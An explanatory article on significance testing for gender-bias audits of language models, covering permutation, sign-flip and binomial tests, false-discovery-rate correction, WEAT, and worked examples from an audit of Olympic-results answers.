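# Permutation tests, binomial tests and false-discovery-rate correction for comparing bias scores across language models

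## What a bias audit measures and what a significance test adds

A bias audit of a language model checks for differences in how the model's output treats social groups, such as women and men. The auditor sends the model many prompts, turns each reply into a number by a fixed rule and averages the numbers into a bias score. The score measures how far the outputs favour one group over another, and it is usually zero when they favour neither. Few scores will be exactly zero even for an unbiased model, because the number of prompts is limited and the model's replies vary. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a score at least as large as the one observed. Permutation tests do this for continuous scores and binomial tests do it for counts of outputs. When an audit runs many tests across several models and metrics, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected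 share of false findings among those reported.

The EU AI Act classes recruitment and employment systems as high risk and requires bias assessment, and New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated tools for employment decisions. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, add that buyers increasingly ask which model scores best on a fairness benchmark. They ran ten audit instruments on ten recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, and converted the results to a common scale, where a score is positive when the output favours men or matches the stereotype and negative when it favours women. The results differed even in sign. A hiring probe that forced a choice between equal candidates mostly favoured women, while freely written text leaned towards the male stereotype. A score of 0.2 from one audit is therefore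 comparable with a 0.2 from another only if the same rule produced both.

Other audits use a stricter design that changes a single detail. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name. If the replies then differ systematically, the name must be the reason. Statistics are needed to judge whether a difference is systematic, but most evaluations don't use them. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring what Matters* that 16.0% of 445 articles introducing a language-model benchmark (a set of tasks with a scoring rule) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

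### Scoring one answer with F1

Many bias scores start from how correct an answer is. For example, in the men's coxed eights rowing event at the 2012 Olympic Games, Germany won gold, Canada silver and Great Britain bronze. Suppose a model names Germany, Canada and the United States.

Precision is the share of the named countries that are right, here 2 of 3. Recall is the share of the true medallists that the answer names, also 2 of 3. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

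F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × (2/3 × 2/3) / (2/3 + 2/3) = 2/3

F1 runs from 0 to 1. When an answer names exactly three countries, precision and recall are always equal, and F1 can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Precision and recall can differ when the answer names more or fewer than three. An answer that names only Germany and Canada has perfect precision, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.8. An answer that names all three medallists plus a fourth country has a precision of 3/4, perfect recall and an F1 of about 0.86. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a model can't earn a good score by naming every country. A list of twenty countries that includes the three medallists has perfect recall but an F1 of only 0.26.

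### Null hypothesis, p-value and the two kinds of error

A null hypothesis is the statement being tested. In a bias audit, it is usually that there is no difference, for example that group membership is unrelated to the score. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) give essentially this definition for the American Statistical Association, along with six principles for using p-values.

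For example, an auditor might ask a model five questions that could refer to either a men's or a women's event, and get only the men's results in all five replies. The null hypothesis is that each reply is equally likely to be about either gender, independently of the others. Under this hypothesis, the probability of five men's replies is (1/2)^5 = 1/32, or about 0.031. A two-sided test also counts five women's replies, which would be just as far from an even split, so its p-value is 2/32, or about 0.063. A one-sided test counts only the direction that the auditor named in advance, so its p-value is about 0.031.

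The auditor compares the p-value with a significance level, a cut-off usually set at 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below it. Such a result is called statistically significant. In the five-question audit, the one-sided test gives a significant result and the two-sided test does not, although both use the same five replies. An auditor who would report a bias in either direction needs the two-sided test and has to choose it before looking at the data. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) distinguish the significance level, which is set in the study design, from the p-value, which is calculated from the data.

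A significance test can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is rejecting a true null hypothesis, so the audit reports a bias that isn't there. A false negative is failing to reject a false null hypothesis, so the audit misses a real bias. The significance level limits the long-run rate of false positives but not of false negatives. For example, with five questions, the smallest p-value a two-sided test can return is 0.063, so at the 0.05 level the audit would miss the bias even in a model that gave the men's results every time.

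The calculation of a p-value assumes the null hypothesis, so the p-value cannot be the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though readers often take it that way. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, including statisticians and methodology instructors. Greenland and colleagues emphasize that a p-value tests the null hypothesis together with every other assumption behind the calculation. If the five replies tend to go the same way for a reason unrelated to gender, such as five near-identical questions, the 1/32 is wrong, and a small p-value may reflect the repetition.

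### An audit of Olympic results

*Sports and Women's Sports* (Biester, 2025) is a useful example because it applies permutation tests, binomial tests and false-discovery-rate correction in one audit of six models. The audit uses official Olympic results from 1988 through 2021, limited to events for teams of three or more that had both a men's and a women's competition. This leaves 338 events in 169 men's and women's pairs. Because the medallists in both events of each pair are known, the audit doesn't need gendered names or lists of stereotyped words.

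The six models were GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B (8 and 70 billion parameters) from Meta, and Mistral Nemo and Mistral Large from Mistral. All six were current in 2024. Newer models have since replaced them, so the scores are of historical interest, but the design works for any model. Biester left the generation settings at their defaults to match what a casual user would get.

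Each event has two kinds of prompt. A specified prompt states the gender, as in "Who won the medals in the women's coxed eights in 2012?" An underspecified prompt asks the same question without the gender. The two events in a pair differ only in gender, so they share one underspecified question, and the 169 pairs yield 169 such questions.

Three student annotators marked the medal-winning countries in the replies. Two of them marked each reply and resolved any disagreements together. Agreement was high even before they did this. Biester also measured it with F1, comparing one annotator's marks with the other's, and the average was 0.98 for the specified prompts and 0.95 for the underspecified ones.

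From the annotated replies Biester computed three bias metrics. Each can run from −1 to +1, and positive values favour men.

The knowledge-based metric is the average F1 on men's events minus the average F1 on women's events, using the specified prompts. Suppose a model names one wrong country for the men's eights, for an F1 of 2/3, and gets the women's eights fully right, for an F1 of 1. That pair contributes 2/3 − 1, or about −0.33. A score far from zero would mean that people who ask about one gender's events get wrong answers more often.

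The explicit-ambiguous metric covers replies that attach a gender to the medallists in response to underspecified prompts. A reply scores +1 if it lists only men's medallists, −1 if it lists only women's and 0 if it lists both. A reply that lists the men's medallists and only mentions that a women's event also took place still scores +1. The metric is the average score of the replies it covers.

The implicit-ambiguous metric covers replies that list medallists without mentioning gender. The scorer calculates the reply's F1 against the men's results and against the women's results, then subtracts the second from the first. For the 2012 eights, suppose the reply is Germany, Canada and Serbia. The men's medallists were Germany, Canada and Great Britain, so the F1 against the men's event is 2/3. The women's medallists were the United States, Canada and the Netherlands, so the F1 against the women's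 event is 1/3. The score is 2/3 − 1/3, or about 0.33.

Biester regards this last kind of bias as potentially the most harmful. A user who sees "men's" in the reply can ask again, but one who gets unlabelled men's results can't tell without looking up the record.

Overlap between the men's and women's podiums also limits the implicit score but not the explicit one, which matters when comparing columns. Canada won a medal in both eights, so a reply that reproduced the men's podium perfectly would score 1 − 1/3, or 0.67, the highest score possible in this case. Where the same three countries won medals in both events, the score is zero whatever the model writes. A model that always gave the men's results without saying so would therefore score below +1 overall, by an amount that depends on how often the podiums overlap.

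### The scores and the tests behind them

The table gives Biester's scores. Each percentage is the share of a model's replies to the underspecified prompts that fell under one of the two ambiguous metrics. The percentages don't always add up to 100 because some replies contained no results. An asterisk marks a score that is significant after correction.

| Model | Average F1 | Knowledge-based | Explicit-ambiguous | Implicit-ambiguous |
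|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.22* (69%) | 0.03 (31%) |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | −0.01 | 0.13* (86%) | 0.28* (14%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | −0.05 | 0.06 (41%) | 0.11* (50%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.04 (44%) | 0.29* (53%) |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.77 | −0.02 | 0.13* (36%) | 0.16* (63%) |
| Mistral Large | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.09* (78%) | 0.27* (21%) |

No knowledge-based score is significant. On the explicit metric, every score is significant except those of the two Llama models. On the implicit metric, Biester reports significant bias for most models. The asterisks in that column come from a rerun of the analysis, in which all six scores except GPT-4o mini's are significant. The rerun excluded events where the model's reply was confused or contradicted itself. One such reply denied that a men's indoor volleyball event had taken place at the 1988 Games and then listed its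 medallists. Excluding these events changed the scores by at most 0.03 and did not change the main findings.

Behind the asterisks are three choices, which Biester sets out in an appendix:

- For the knowledge-based and implicit-ambiguous metrics, a permutation test with 10,000 shuffles, each of which assigns gender to the F1 scores at random.
- For the explicit-ambiguous metric, a binomial test. Its null hypothesis is that a reply listing only one gender's medallists lists the women's 50% of the time. Replies that list both genders do not enter the test.
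- For all the p-values behind the table, a false-discovery-rate correction at 0.05. Six models and three metrics make 18 tests.

The appendix does not state whether the tests were one-sided or two-sided, which, as the five-question audit showed, can decide a borderline case.

Biester concludes that the models know about as much about women's events as about men's, and that the bias appears when the question leaves the gender open. The second claim is well supported. The tests cannot establish the first, because a non-significant result does not show that the difference is zero. As Greenland and colleagues explain, a large p-value leaves many other hypotheses at least as compatible with the data as the null. The small size of the knowledge-based scores, all between −0.05 and 0.01, is better evidence of near-equality than their lack of significance.

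Averages can also hide opposite tendencies. When Biester pooled the underspecified replies of all six models by sport, fencing averaged 0.43, swimming 0.36 and rowing 0.28, all towards men, while artistic gymnastics averaged −0.32, towards women. Biester suggests that the gymnastics result arises because people tend to see it as a feminine sport and American television has long given women gymnasts a large share of coverage. The explanation is plausible, but the breakdown is post hoc and the sport averages come without p-values.

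### Eighteen scores at once

Picking out the large scores in this table is not a reliable substitute for testing them. The explicit scores of GPT-4o mini (0.22) and Mistral Large (0.09) are both significant, but that of Llama 3.1 8B (0.06) is not, although it is not far below Mistral Large's.

Part of the explanation is the number of replies behind each score. With 169 underspecified questions, Mistral Large's 78% comes to about 132 explicit replies, and a score of 0.09 means roughly 12 more men's-only than women's-only replies. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives about 69 explicit replies and an excess of four. An excess of four gives its smallest p-value when those four are the only one-sided replies. If men's-only and women's-only replies were equally likely, all four would fall on the same side with probability 2 × (1/2)^4 = 0.125, so this score could not have been significant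 at the 0.05 level.

Knowing the number of replies is not enough to judge a score either. A hundred explicit replies could average 0.13 because 13 list only men and 87 list both, or because 56 list only men, 43 list only women and one lists both. If men-only and women-only replies were equally likely, a 13 to 0 split would almost never occur, but a split like 56 to 43 would be quite common. The table does not show which case applies. The F1-based scores have a similar problem. GPT-4o's 0.28 on the implicit metric rests on about 24 replies, and whether that is enough depends on how widely the individual scores vary, which an average does not show.

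Running more tests makes false positives more likely. At a significance level of 0.05, a test of a true null hypothesis comes out positive up to one time in twenty, so 18 tests on six unbiased models would still produce 0.9 false positives on average. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95^18, or about 60%. This is why Wasserstein and Lazar ask researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored, and why a single significant result in an uncorrected table of this size is weak evidence. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 contrasts for their study of names, twice as many as in the Olympic audit. Without correction, one or two of these could be expected to look significant even if there were no bias, and none were significant after correction.

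## How label shuffling builds a null distribution

To judge a bias score such as GPT-4o's 0.28, an auditor has to compare it with the scores that chance alone would produce. A null distribution lists the values a statistic could take if the null hypothesis were true, with the probability of each. For the five replies about men's and women's events, a simple formula gave these probabilities. No such formula exists for F1 scores, which take only a few values and cluster at 1 when a model knows the subject well. A permutation test instead builds the null distribution from the observed scores. Ronald Fisher described the idea in 1935, and *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) credits E. J. G. Pitman with its first complete mathematical framework.

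### The procedure

If gender has nothing to do with the scores, the labels "men" and "women" are arbitrary, and any other way of handing out the same labels was just as likely. The test uses this fact as follows:

1. Choose a statistic, such as the average F1 on men's events minus the average F1 on women's events, and calculate it with the real labels.
2. Pool all the scores and set the labels aside.
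3. Reassign the labels, keeping the size of each group the same.
4. Recalculate the statistic.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every possible assignment or, if there are too many, for a large random sample.
6. Find the share of assignments, counting the real one, whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one. That share is the one-sided p-value.

For example, suppose a model answers six unrelated questions. Its F1 scores are 1, 1 and 2/3 on the three men's events and 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3 on the three women's events. The averages are 8/9 and 4/9, so the observed difference is 4/9, or about 0.44. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six scores get the label "men", and they give these differences:

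| Men's average minus women's average | Number of splits |
|---|---|
| 4/9 | 2 |
| 2/9 | 4 |
| 0 | 8 |
| −2/9 | 4 |
| −4/9 | 2 |

This table is the null distribution. Two splits reach 4/9 because either of the pool's two scores of 2/3 can join the two perfect scores. The one-sided p-value is therefore 2/20 = 0.10. A two-sided test also counts the two splits at −4/9, so its p-value is 4/20 = 0.20.

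The observed difference, 4/9, is the largest that any split of these six scores can give, but the auditor still can't reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level because there are too few splits. With three scores in each group and no ties, there are 20 splits, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four in each group, there are 70 splits, and the smallest p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

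Winkler and colleagues note that the statistic can be a difference in medians or in trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme scores, instead of a difference in averages. The auditor has to choose the statistic before looking at the results, for the same reason they have to choose between a one-sided and a two-sided test beforehand.

Step 6 counts splits whose difference equals or exceeds the observed one. A computer that stores 1/3 and 2/3 as rounded decimals may treat two equal sums as different and miss some ties, which makes the p-value too small. Counting in whole thirds avoids the problem.

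### Why exchangeability makes the test exact

The test assumes that scores are exchangeable, meaning that when the null hypothesis is true, reassigning the labels leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If an auditor knows the six scores in the example but not which events they came from, each of the 20 splits is then equally likely to be the real one. Two of the splits give a one-sided p-value of 0.10, so the probability of a p-value that low is exactly 2/20. Another four give a p-value of 0.30, so the probability of 0.30 or less is 6/20. The same reasoning applies to any other six scores, so the auditor doesn't need to know how a model's scores are distributed.

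This makes the test exact, meaning that the false-positive rate stays at or below the significance level in samples of any size, without assuming a normal distribution. The rate can be well below that level. In the example, it is zero at the 0.05 level because no split gives a p-value under 0.10. Hemerik and Goeman (2018), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, prove the general result and show that ties usually make the test conservative, so it produces fewer false positives than the level allows. Ties are common in F1 scores from short lists of countries.

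The auditor can recover the full 0.05 with a method that Hemerik and Goeman trace to Wassily Hoeffding in 1952. When the observed result lies exactly on the boundary, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis with a fixed probability. In the example that probability is one half, so the auditor would toss a coin. Two auditors with the same data could then reach opposite conclusions, which is undesirable in a published audit.

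Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Winkler and colleagues point out that correlated scores can still be exchangeable if every pair is correlated to the same degree. But the scores must have identical distributions, and audits can violate this requirement. Suppose most of the men's questions concern recent Games and most of the women's questions concern older ones. A model that knows recent Games better would score higher on the men's events even without gender bias, and the test would often give a small p-value. Scores that vary more in one group than in the other also violate exchangeability, even if the averages are equal.

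One remedy is to shuffle labels only within sets of comparable scores, which Winkler and colleagues call exchangeability blocks. In the Olympic case, an auditor could shuffle the labels within each Games, so that every reassignment keeps each gender's mix of recent and old events unchanged.

Some restrictions on the shuffles make the test invalid. Hemerik and Goeman show that the allowed rearrangements must form a mathematical group. This means that the set includes leaving the labels unchanged, that each rearrangement can be undone by one in the set, and that doing any two in succession is equivalent to doing one in the set. The reachable arrangements are then the same whichever of them is the real one. Shuffling within blocks meets this condition. Researchers have also used "balanced" shuffles, in which each new group takes half its members from each old group, but these don't form a group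 in the mathematical sense. The real arrangement is never balanced, so the test compares it with a set it cannot belong to and can produce too many false positives.

### Swapping within pairs

In the Olympic audit, the men's and women's versions of the same event form a natural block of two. A sign-flip test keeps each pair of scores together and swaps the two labels with probability one half. A swap turns a difference of +1/3 into −1/3, which gives the test its name.

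The implicit-ambiguous metric needs this version of the test, because each reply gets two F1 scores, one against the men's results and one against the women's. Suppose six replies score as follows:

| Reply | F1 against men's results | F1 against women's results | Difference in thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 2/3 | −1 |
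| 6 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The differences add up to 9 thirds, so the bias score is 9/18, or 0.5. Six replies have 2^6 = 64 possible sign patterns. The largest possible sum is 11 thirds, when all six differences are positive. Making one of the three smallest differences negative lowers the sum by 2, to 9, and any other change lowers it further. Four patterns therefore give a sum of at least 9 thirds, one with 11 and three with 9. The one-sided p-value is 4/64 = 0.0625 and the two-sided p-value is 8/64 = 0.125.

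An auditor who ignored the pairs would pool the twelve scores and split them freely into two groups of six. Of the 924 possible splits, 16 are at least as favourable to men as the real one, for a one-sided p-value of 0.017 and a two-sided one of 0.035. The same six replies then give a significant result at the 0.05 level, but only because the scores were wrongly shuffled across pairs.

The two scores of one reply are related because they come from the same list of countries. A reply that matches the men's podium usually can't also match the women's, so when one score is high the other tends to be low. The difference between them therefore varies more from reply to reply than it would if the scores were unrelated. Free shuffling breaks that link and produces a null distribution that is too narrow. In the example, the standard deviation of the sum (roughly its typical distance from zero) is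 5 thirds under sign flips but only 3.9 thirds under free shuffling, so free shuffling makes the observed sum of 9 look more unusual than it is.

The knowledge-based metric has the opposite problem. It compares separate replies about the men's and women's events, and both are likely to be good for well-documented events and poor for obscure ones. Suppose a model scores 1, 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 on five men's events and 1/3 lower on each of the matching women's events. Only one of the 32 ways to assign signs to the five differences reaches the observed sum, so the one-sided p-value is 0.03. If all ten scores are shuffled freely, 24 of the 252 splits reach it, and the p-value rises to 0.095 because the differences between easy and hard events obscure the constant gap between genders.

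Pairs with equal scores don't affect a sign-flip test, because their difference is zero and flipping its sign changes nothing. The strongest models can have many such pairs. Mistral Large averaged an F1 of 0.97 over 338 specified prompts. If each imperfect reply named one wrong country, about 30 replies were imperfect, so its knowledge-based test rests on at most about 30 of the audit's 169 pairs.

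Biester does not say whether the 10,000 shuffles assigned gender within each event or across all events. If it was across events, the implicit-ambiguous p-values are probably too small and the knowledge-based ones probably too large. Some of the asterisks on the implicit metric might therefore be wrong, and the test might have missed a small knowledge gap.

The published figures are enough to answer this question for one model, Llama 3.1 70B. Under sign flips, the standard deviation of the average difference can't exceed 1/√n for n replies, because no single difference is larger than 1. Llama 3.1 70B has about 90 implicit replies, so the limit is about 0.105. Its score of 0.29 is therefore at least 2.7 standard deviations from zero, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.006 or less before correction. The result would be significant at the 0.05 level even if the test had ignored the pairs.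 The same calculation is inconclusive for the other models. Mistral Large's score of 0.27 comes from about 35 replies and could be as little as 1.6 standard deviations from zero, so the individual F1 scores are needed to determine whether it would keep its asterisk under a sign-flip test.

### Counting every pattern without listing them

Six replies have 64 sign patterns, which a person can check by hand. For 169 pairs there are about 7 × 10^50, far too many for any computer to list. *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell, 2022) gives an exact method that avoids listing them by adding the items one at a time and tracking how often each sum occurs.

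With the six replies above, the first contributes +3 or −3. Adding the second, which contributes +2 or −2, gives sums of 5, 1, −1 and −5, each with probability 1/4. The third contributes +1 or −1, giving eight patterns but only seven different sums, because two of the patterns sum to zero. The gap widens with every reply, and after all six the 64 patterns have only 12 different sums. The program needs to store only those sums and their probabilities.

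The method requires whole-number scores, and F1 scores can be rescaled to meet this condition. When an event has three medallists and a reply names two, three or four countries, every possible F1 score is a multiple of 1/105. With 169 replies, the sum of the differences can then take at most 35,491 values. Zmigrod and colleagues also use the fast Fourier transform to combine the items faster. In their simulation, which compared two grammar-tagging systems on 10,000 sentences, this version took about a tenth of a second and was ten times as fast as drawing 20,000 random shuffles. The method needs an extension to handle an F1 score calculated from the pooled counts of all replies instead of an average of separate scores.

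### Random shuffles and p-values of zero

Most audits take a random sample of the possible shuffles, an idea that Meyer Dwass first examined in 1957. Let B be the number of random shuffles and b the number of them that give a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one. The obvious p-value is b/B. The correct one is

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

The added one counts the real arrangement, which is one of the possible arrangements and always matches the observed score. For example, if 37 of 10,000 shuffles match or exceed the observed score, the p-value is 38/10,001, or about 0.0038. If none do, it is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. The p-value is never zero, because the observed result is possible under the null hypothesis.

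In *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, Phipson and Smyth (2010) calculate how much the mistake raises the false-positive rate. If the null hypothesis is true and there are no ties, the observed statistic is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 statistics. No shuffle exceeds it with probability 1/(B + 1), in which case an auditor who uses b/B reports a p-value of zero. At a significance level of 0.05, the false-positive rate with 20 shuffles is 2/21, or 9.5%, almost double the intended rate. With 10,000 shuffles it is 501/10,001, or 5.01%, which is harmless for a single test.

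The error becomes serious when there are many tests, because a p-value of zero remains significant after any correction. Phipson and Smyth give the example of a study that tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none had any effect. The risk in a bias audit is smaller. If 18 true null hypotheses were each tested with 100 shuffles, the expected number of zero p-values would be 18/101, or about 0.18. With Biester's 10,000 shuffles it would be about 0.002, so it hardly matters which formula produced the table of Olympic scores.

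The formula slightly overstates the p-value when the same shuffle can come up more than once, as it can in most software. Phipson and Smyth give the example of two groups of five, which have 252 splits. If none of 100 random shuffles reaches the observed difference, the formula gives 0.0099, while the exact value is 0.0080. The gap shrinks as the number of possible arrangements grows. For groups this small, listing all 252 splits is simpler.

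A permutation test that uses random shuffles is still exact if the real arrangement of labels is included among them. The false-positive rate then stays at or below the significance level for any number of shuffles. Phipson and Smyth argued this by comparing the test with a simulation that generates new data sets from a known null distribution. Hemerik and Goeman consider that proof incomplete because shuffled data sets all reuse the same scores, so they are not independent draws from a null distribution.

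Their own proof starts from the pooled scores. If the scores are exchangeable, the real arrangement is a random draw from all the arrangements of that pool. When the shuffles form a group, each random shuffle is also a random draw from the same set. Under the null hypothesis, the real arrangement and the B shuffles are therefore B + 1 interchangeable draws, so the chance that the real arrangement ranks among the top 5% is at most 5%.

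Using few shuffles reduces power, the ability to detect a real difference, but doesn't create extra false positives. It also makes the p-value vary more between runs. If the p-value from the full set of arrangements is 0.05, estimates will typically vary by about 0.007 with 1,000 shuffles and about 0.002 with 10,000. An auditor can make a result reproducible by publishing the random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of shuffles. An audit that corrects for multiple tests needs more shuffles than a single test because its smallest p-values must meet stricter thresholds.

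### The word-embedding association test

Bias researchers were using permutation tests to study word embeddings by 2016. A word embedding represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers calculated from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors, and the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) used these similarities to look for human stereotypes in text from the web. Its word-embedding association test (WEAT) takes two lists of target words, such as male and female names, and two lists of attribute words, such as career and family words.

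Each target word's score is its average similarity to the first attribute list minus its average similarity to the second. The test statistic is the sum of the scores in one target list minus the sum in the other. The test then pools the target words and splits them into two equal lists in every possible way, as in the example with six F1 scores. With eight male and eight female names, there are 12,870 splits. The paper's text describes shuffling the attribute words, but its formula shuffles the target words, and later work has followed the formula.

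Caliskan and colleagues found that male names were more closely associated with career words than female names were, with a p-value of 0.001. Flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, and European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were. The researchers replicated every human association they tested. Their ten comparisons used between 6 and 32 target words on each side, and the largest p-value was 0.018.

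Their formula counts only the splits that strictly exceed the observed statistic, so it leaves out the real split and gives a p-value of zero when the observed result is the most extreme. Later studies also leave out the real split. *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings* (2020) used 100,000 shuffles and divided the number of higher results by the total, without adding one. The sampling procedure that Zmigrod and colleagues give as a baseline for their exact method also returns b/B.

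*Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) includes a table that compares single words, such as "door" and "curtain", and reports p-values of 0.0 as highly significant. Two words can be split in only two ways, so the smallest correct p-value is 1/2, and no such comparison can be significant. The paper's broader criticism of WEAT doesn't depend on these p-values. With one word on each side, WEAT's effect size is always +2 or −2, the largest possible magnitude, however small the difference in similarity. The direction can also depend on the attribute words. "Door" was more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman".

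WEAT treats the words as the observations. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an earlier draft of the WEAT paper, notes that the method has no counterpart to the human subjects of a psychological experiment and can't measure how much people vary. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2024) points out that shuffling the word lists accounts for uncertainty about which words the researcher chose, but not for uncertainty in the vectors, which is greater for rare words because there is less text to learn them from. A small p-value from WEAT is therefore evidence that the two lists differ in this particular embedding, but it doesn't show that an embedding trained on another sample of text would give the same result.

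Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, claim that WEAT creates false confidence because it averages each word's similarities before testing. They simulated data with no bias, using eight words in each list, and picked out one data set with a low p-value and an effect size of 1.27. When they plotted its individual distances, they saw no clear bias. This example is not evidence against the test, because they say that they chose an unusual data set. The simulated word scores are exchangeable, so a permutation test gives p-values of 0.05 or less in at most 5% of such data sets.

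They also report that about 38% of their unbiased data sets had an effect size at least as extreme as this one. That figure is hard to reconcile with their description, because with eight independent scores on each side and no real difference, an effect size of 1.27 or more in either direction should occur less than 2% of the time. Their other objections are more persuasive. The word lists are short, and the original studies included no neutral words, so readers can't tell whether a significant association is larger than those of ordinary words. When Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak added neutral words and modelled every distance separately, most of the differences were small and uncertain.

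Researchers soon applied the test to language models. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) ran 92 association tests on systems including BERT, GPT and GPT-2. It used the vectors these models compute for words in context and for whole sentences, instead of a fixed table of word vectors, but kept the shuffling procedure from 2017.

Short word lists remained a weakness of label shuffling. In *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021) trained embeddings on English Wikipedia and measured how strongly each occupation in a set was associated with eight female words, such as "she" and "daughter", compared with eight male ones. For each occupation, they shuffled the 16 gendered words and counted how often the shuffled bias was at least as large as the real one in either direction.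 After correction for multiple tests, only the two occupations with the strongest female association were significant. Most of the occupations were significant under a different test, based on how often the words appeared near each other in the text.

Valentini and colleagues conclude that permutation tests lack power when the word lists are small. A likely cause is that words such as "he", "son" and "brother" differ a great deal in how closely they are associated with any one occupation, so an average over eight of them is imprecise. With three scores in each group, the obstacle was the small number of possible splits, but 16 words can be split into two groups of eight in 12,870 ways. The smallest two-sided p-value is therefore 2/12,870, or about 0.00016, which is low enough to survive correction for about 300 tests.

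The two tests also measure different things. The second test counts every appearance of the words in the text as a separate observation, so it has far more data, and a significant result means that the association is unlikely to be due to chance variation in those counts. The permutation test has only 16 observations, and a significant result means that the association is consistent across the gendered words, relative to how much those words vary. An audit that shuffles the scores of eight men's and eight women's names, each averaged over thousands of prompts, has the same limit. More prompts make each name's score more precise, but the test still has only 16 scores to shuffle.

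## What a permutation test on F1 scores does and does not test

An auditor who shuffles the group labels on F1 scores usually wants to know whether a model answers one group's questions better on average. Shuffling tests a stricter hypothesis, the sharp null, that the two groups' scores have the same distribution. The weak null is only that one summary of the scores, such as the mean, is equal for both groups. The sharp null implies the weak null, but two groups can have equal means and very different distributions.

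Suppose a model names two of the three medal-winning countries and one wrong country for every women's event, scoring an F1 of 2/3 each time. For men's events, it names all three correctly two-thirds of the time and none otherwise. The mean F1 is 2/3 for both, so the weak null is true and the sharp null is false. If the audit has 400 women's questions and 100 men's questions, a permutation test on the difference in means will be significant at the 0.05 level about a third of the time. An auditor who concluded from a significant result that the model knows less about one gender's events would be wrong.

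Dwivedi and Soni (2026) also mix up the two hypotheses in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, which tests whether adding worked examples to a prompt improves how well five language models sort news articles by topic. They state a weak null, that expected F1 is the same with and without the examples, but their test shuffles predictions between the two conditions, which assumes the sharp null that the examples make no difference to the predictions at all. Their largest effect, a rise in F1 from 0.53 to 0.86 for Llama 3.1 8B, is too big for the distinction to matter, but the distinction could change the result in a borderline case.

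### Why unequal groups cause false positives

DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, explain the problem by comparing two variances. Let group X have n_X scores with variance σX², let group Y have n_Y scores with variance σY², and let λ = n_X/n_Y. The statistic is the difference in means multiplied by √n_X, a constant that doesn't affect the p-value. If the auditor could repeat the audit many times with new questions, the variance of this statistic would be

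σX² + λσY²

Shuffling deals both groups from the same pool of scores. When the means are equal, the variance of the pool, σ²pooled, is the average of σX² and σY² weighted by group size. The variance of the shuffled statistic is then

(1 + λ)σ²pooled = λσX² + σY²

Both expressions contain the same two variances, but λ multiplies σY² in the first and σX² in the second. They are equal only if the groups have the same size (λ = 1) or the same variance. Otherwise the null distribution is too narrow or too wide, and the test has the wrong false-positive rate. The table gives the false-positive rate for a two-sided test at the 0.05 level when the means are equal and the groups are large.

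| Group X | Group Y | Real variance | Shuffled variance | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 scores, variance 1 | 100 scores, variance 4 | 13 | 7 | 15% |
| 300 scores, variance 4 | 100 scores, variance 1 | 7 | 13 | 0.8% |
| 200 scores, variance 1 | 200 scores, variance 4 | 5 | 5 | 5% |

In the first row, most of the uncertainty comes from the small group, which has only 100 scores that vary widely. Shuffling moves about 75 of those scores into the larger group, where they have less effect on the mean, so the shuffled differences vary too little. In the second row, the widely varying scores start in the larger group, and the test rejects so rarely that it will miss real differences. F1 scores can't have a variance above 0.25, but the rates depend only on the ratio of the two standard deviations, so values of 0.2 and 0.4 give the same rates as the table.

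Collecting more questions doesn't help if the proportions stay the same. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, show that the false-positive rate can get arbitrarily close to 100% when the smaller group has a much larger variance. They also warn about errors of direction. The 15% in the first row of the table splits evenly between results that favour X and results that favour Y, so if Y's true mean were very slightly higher, the auditor would still report a significant advantage for X about 7.5% of the time.

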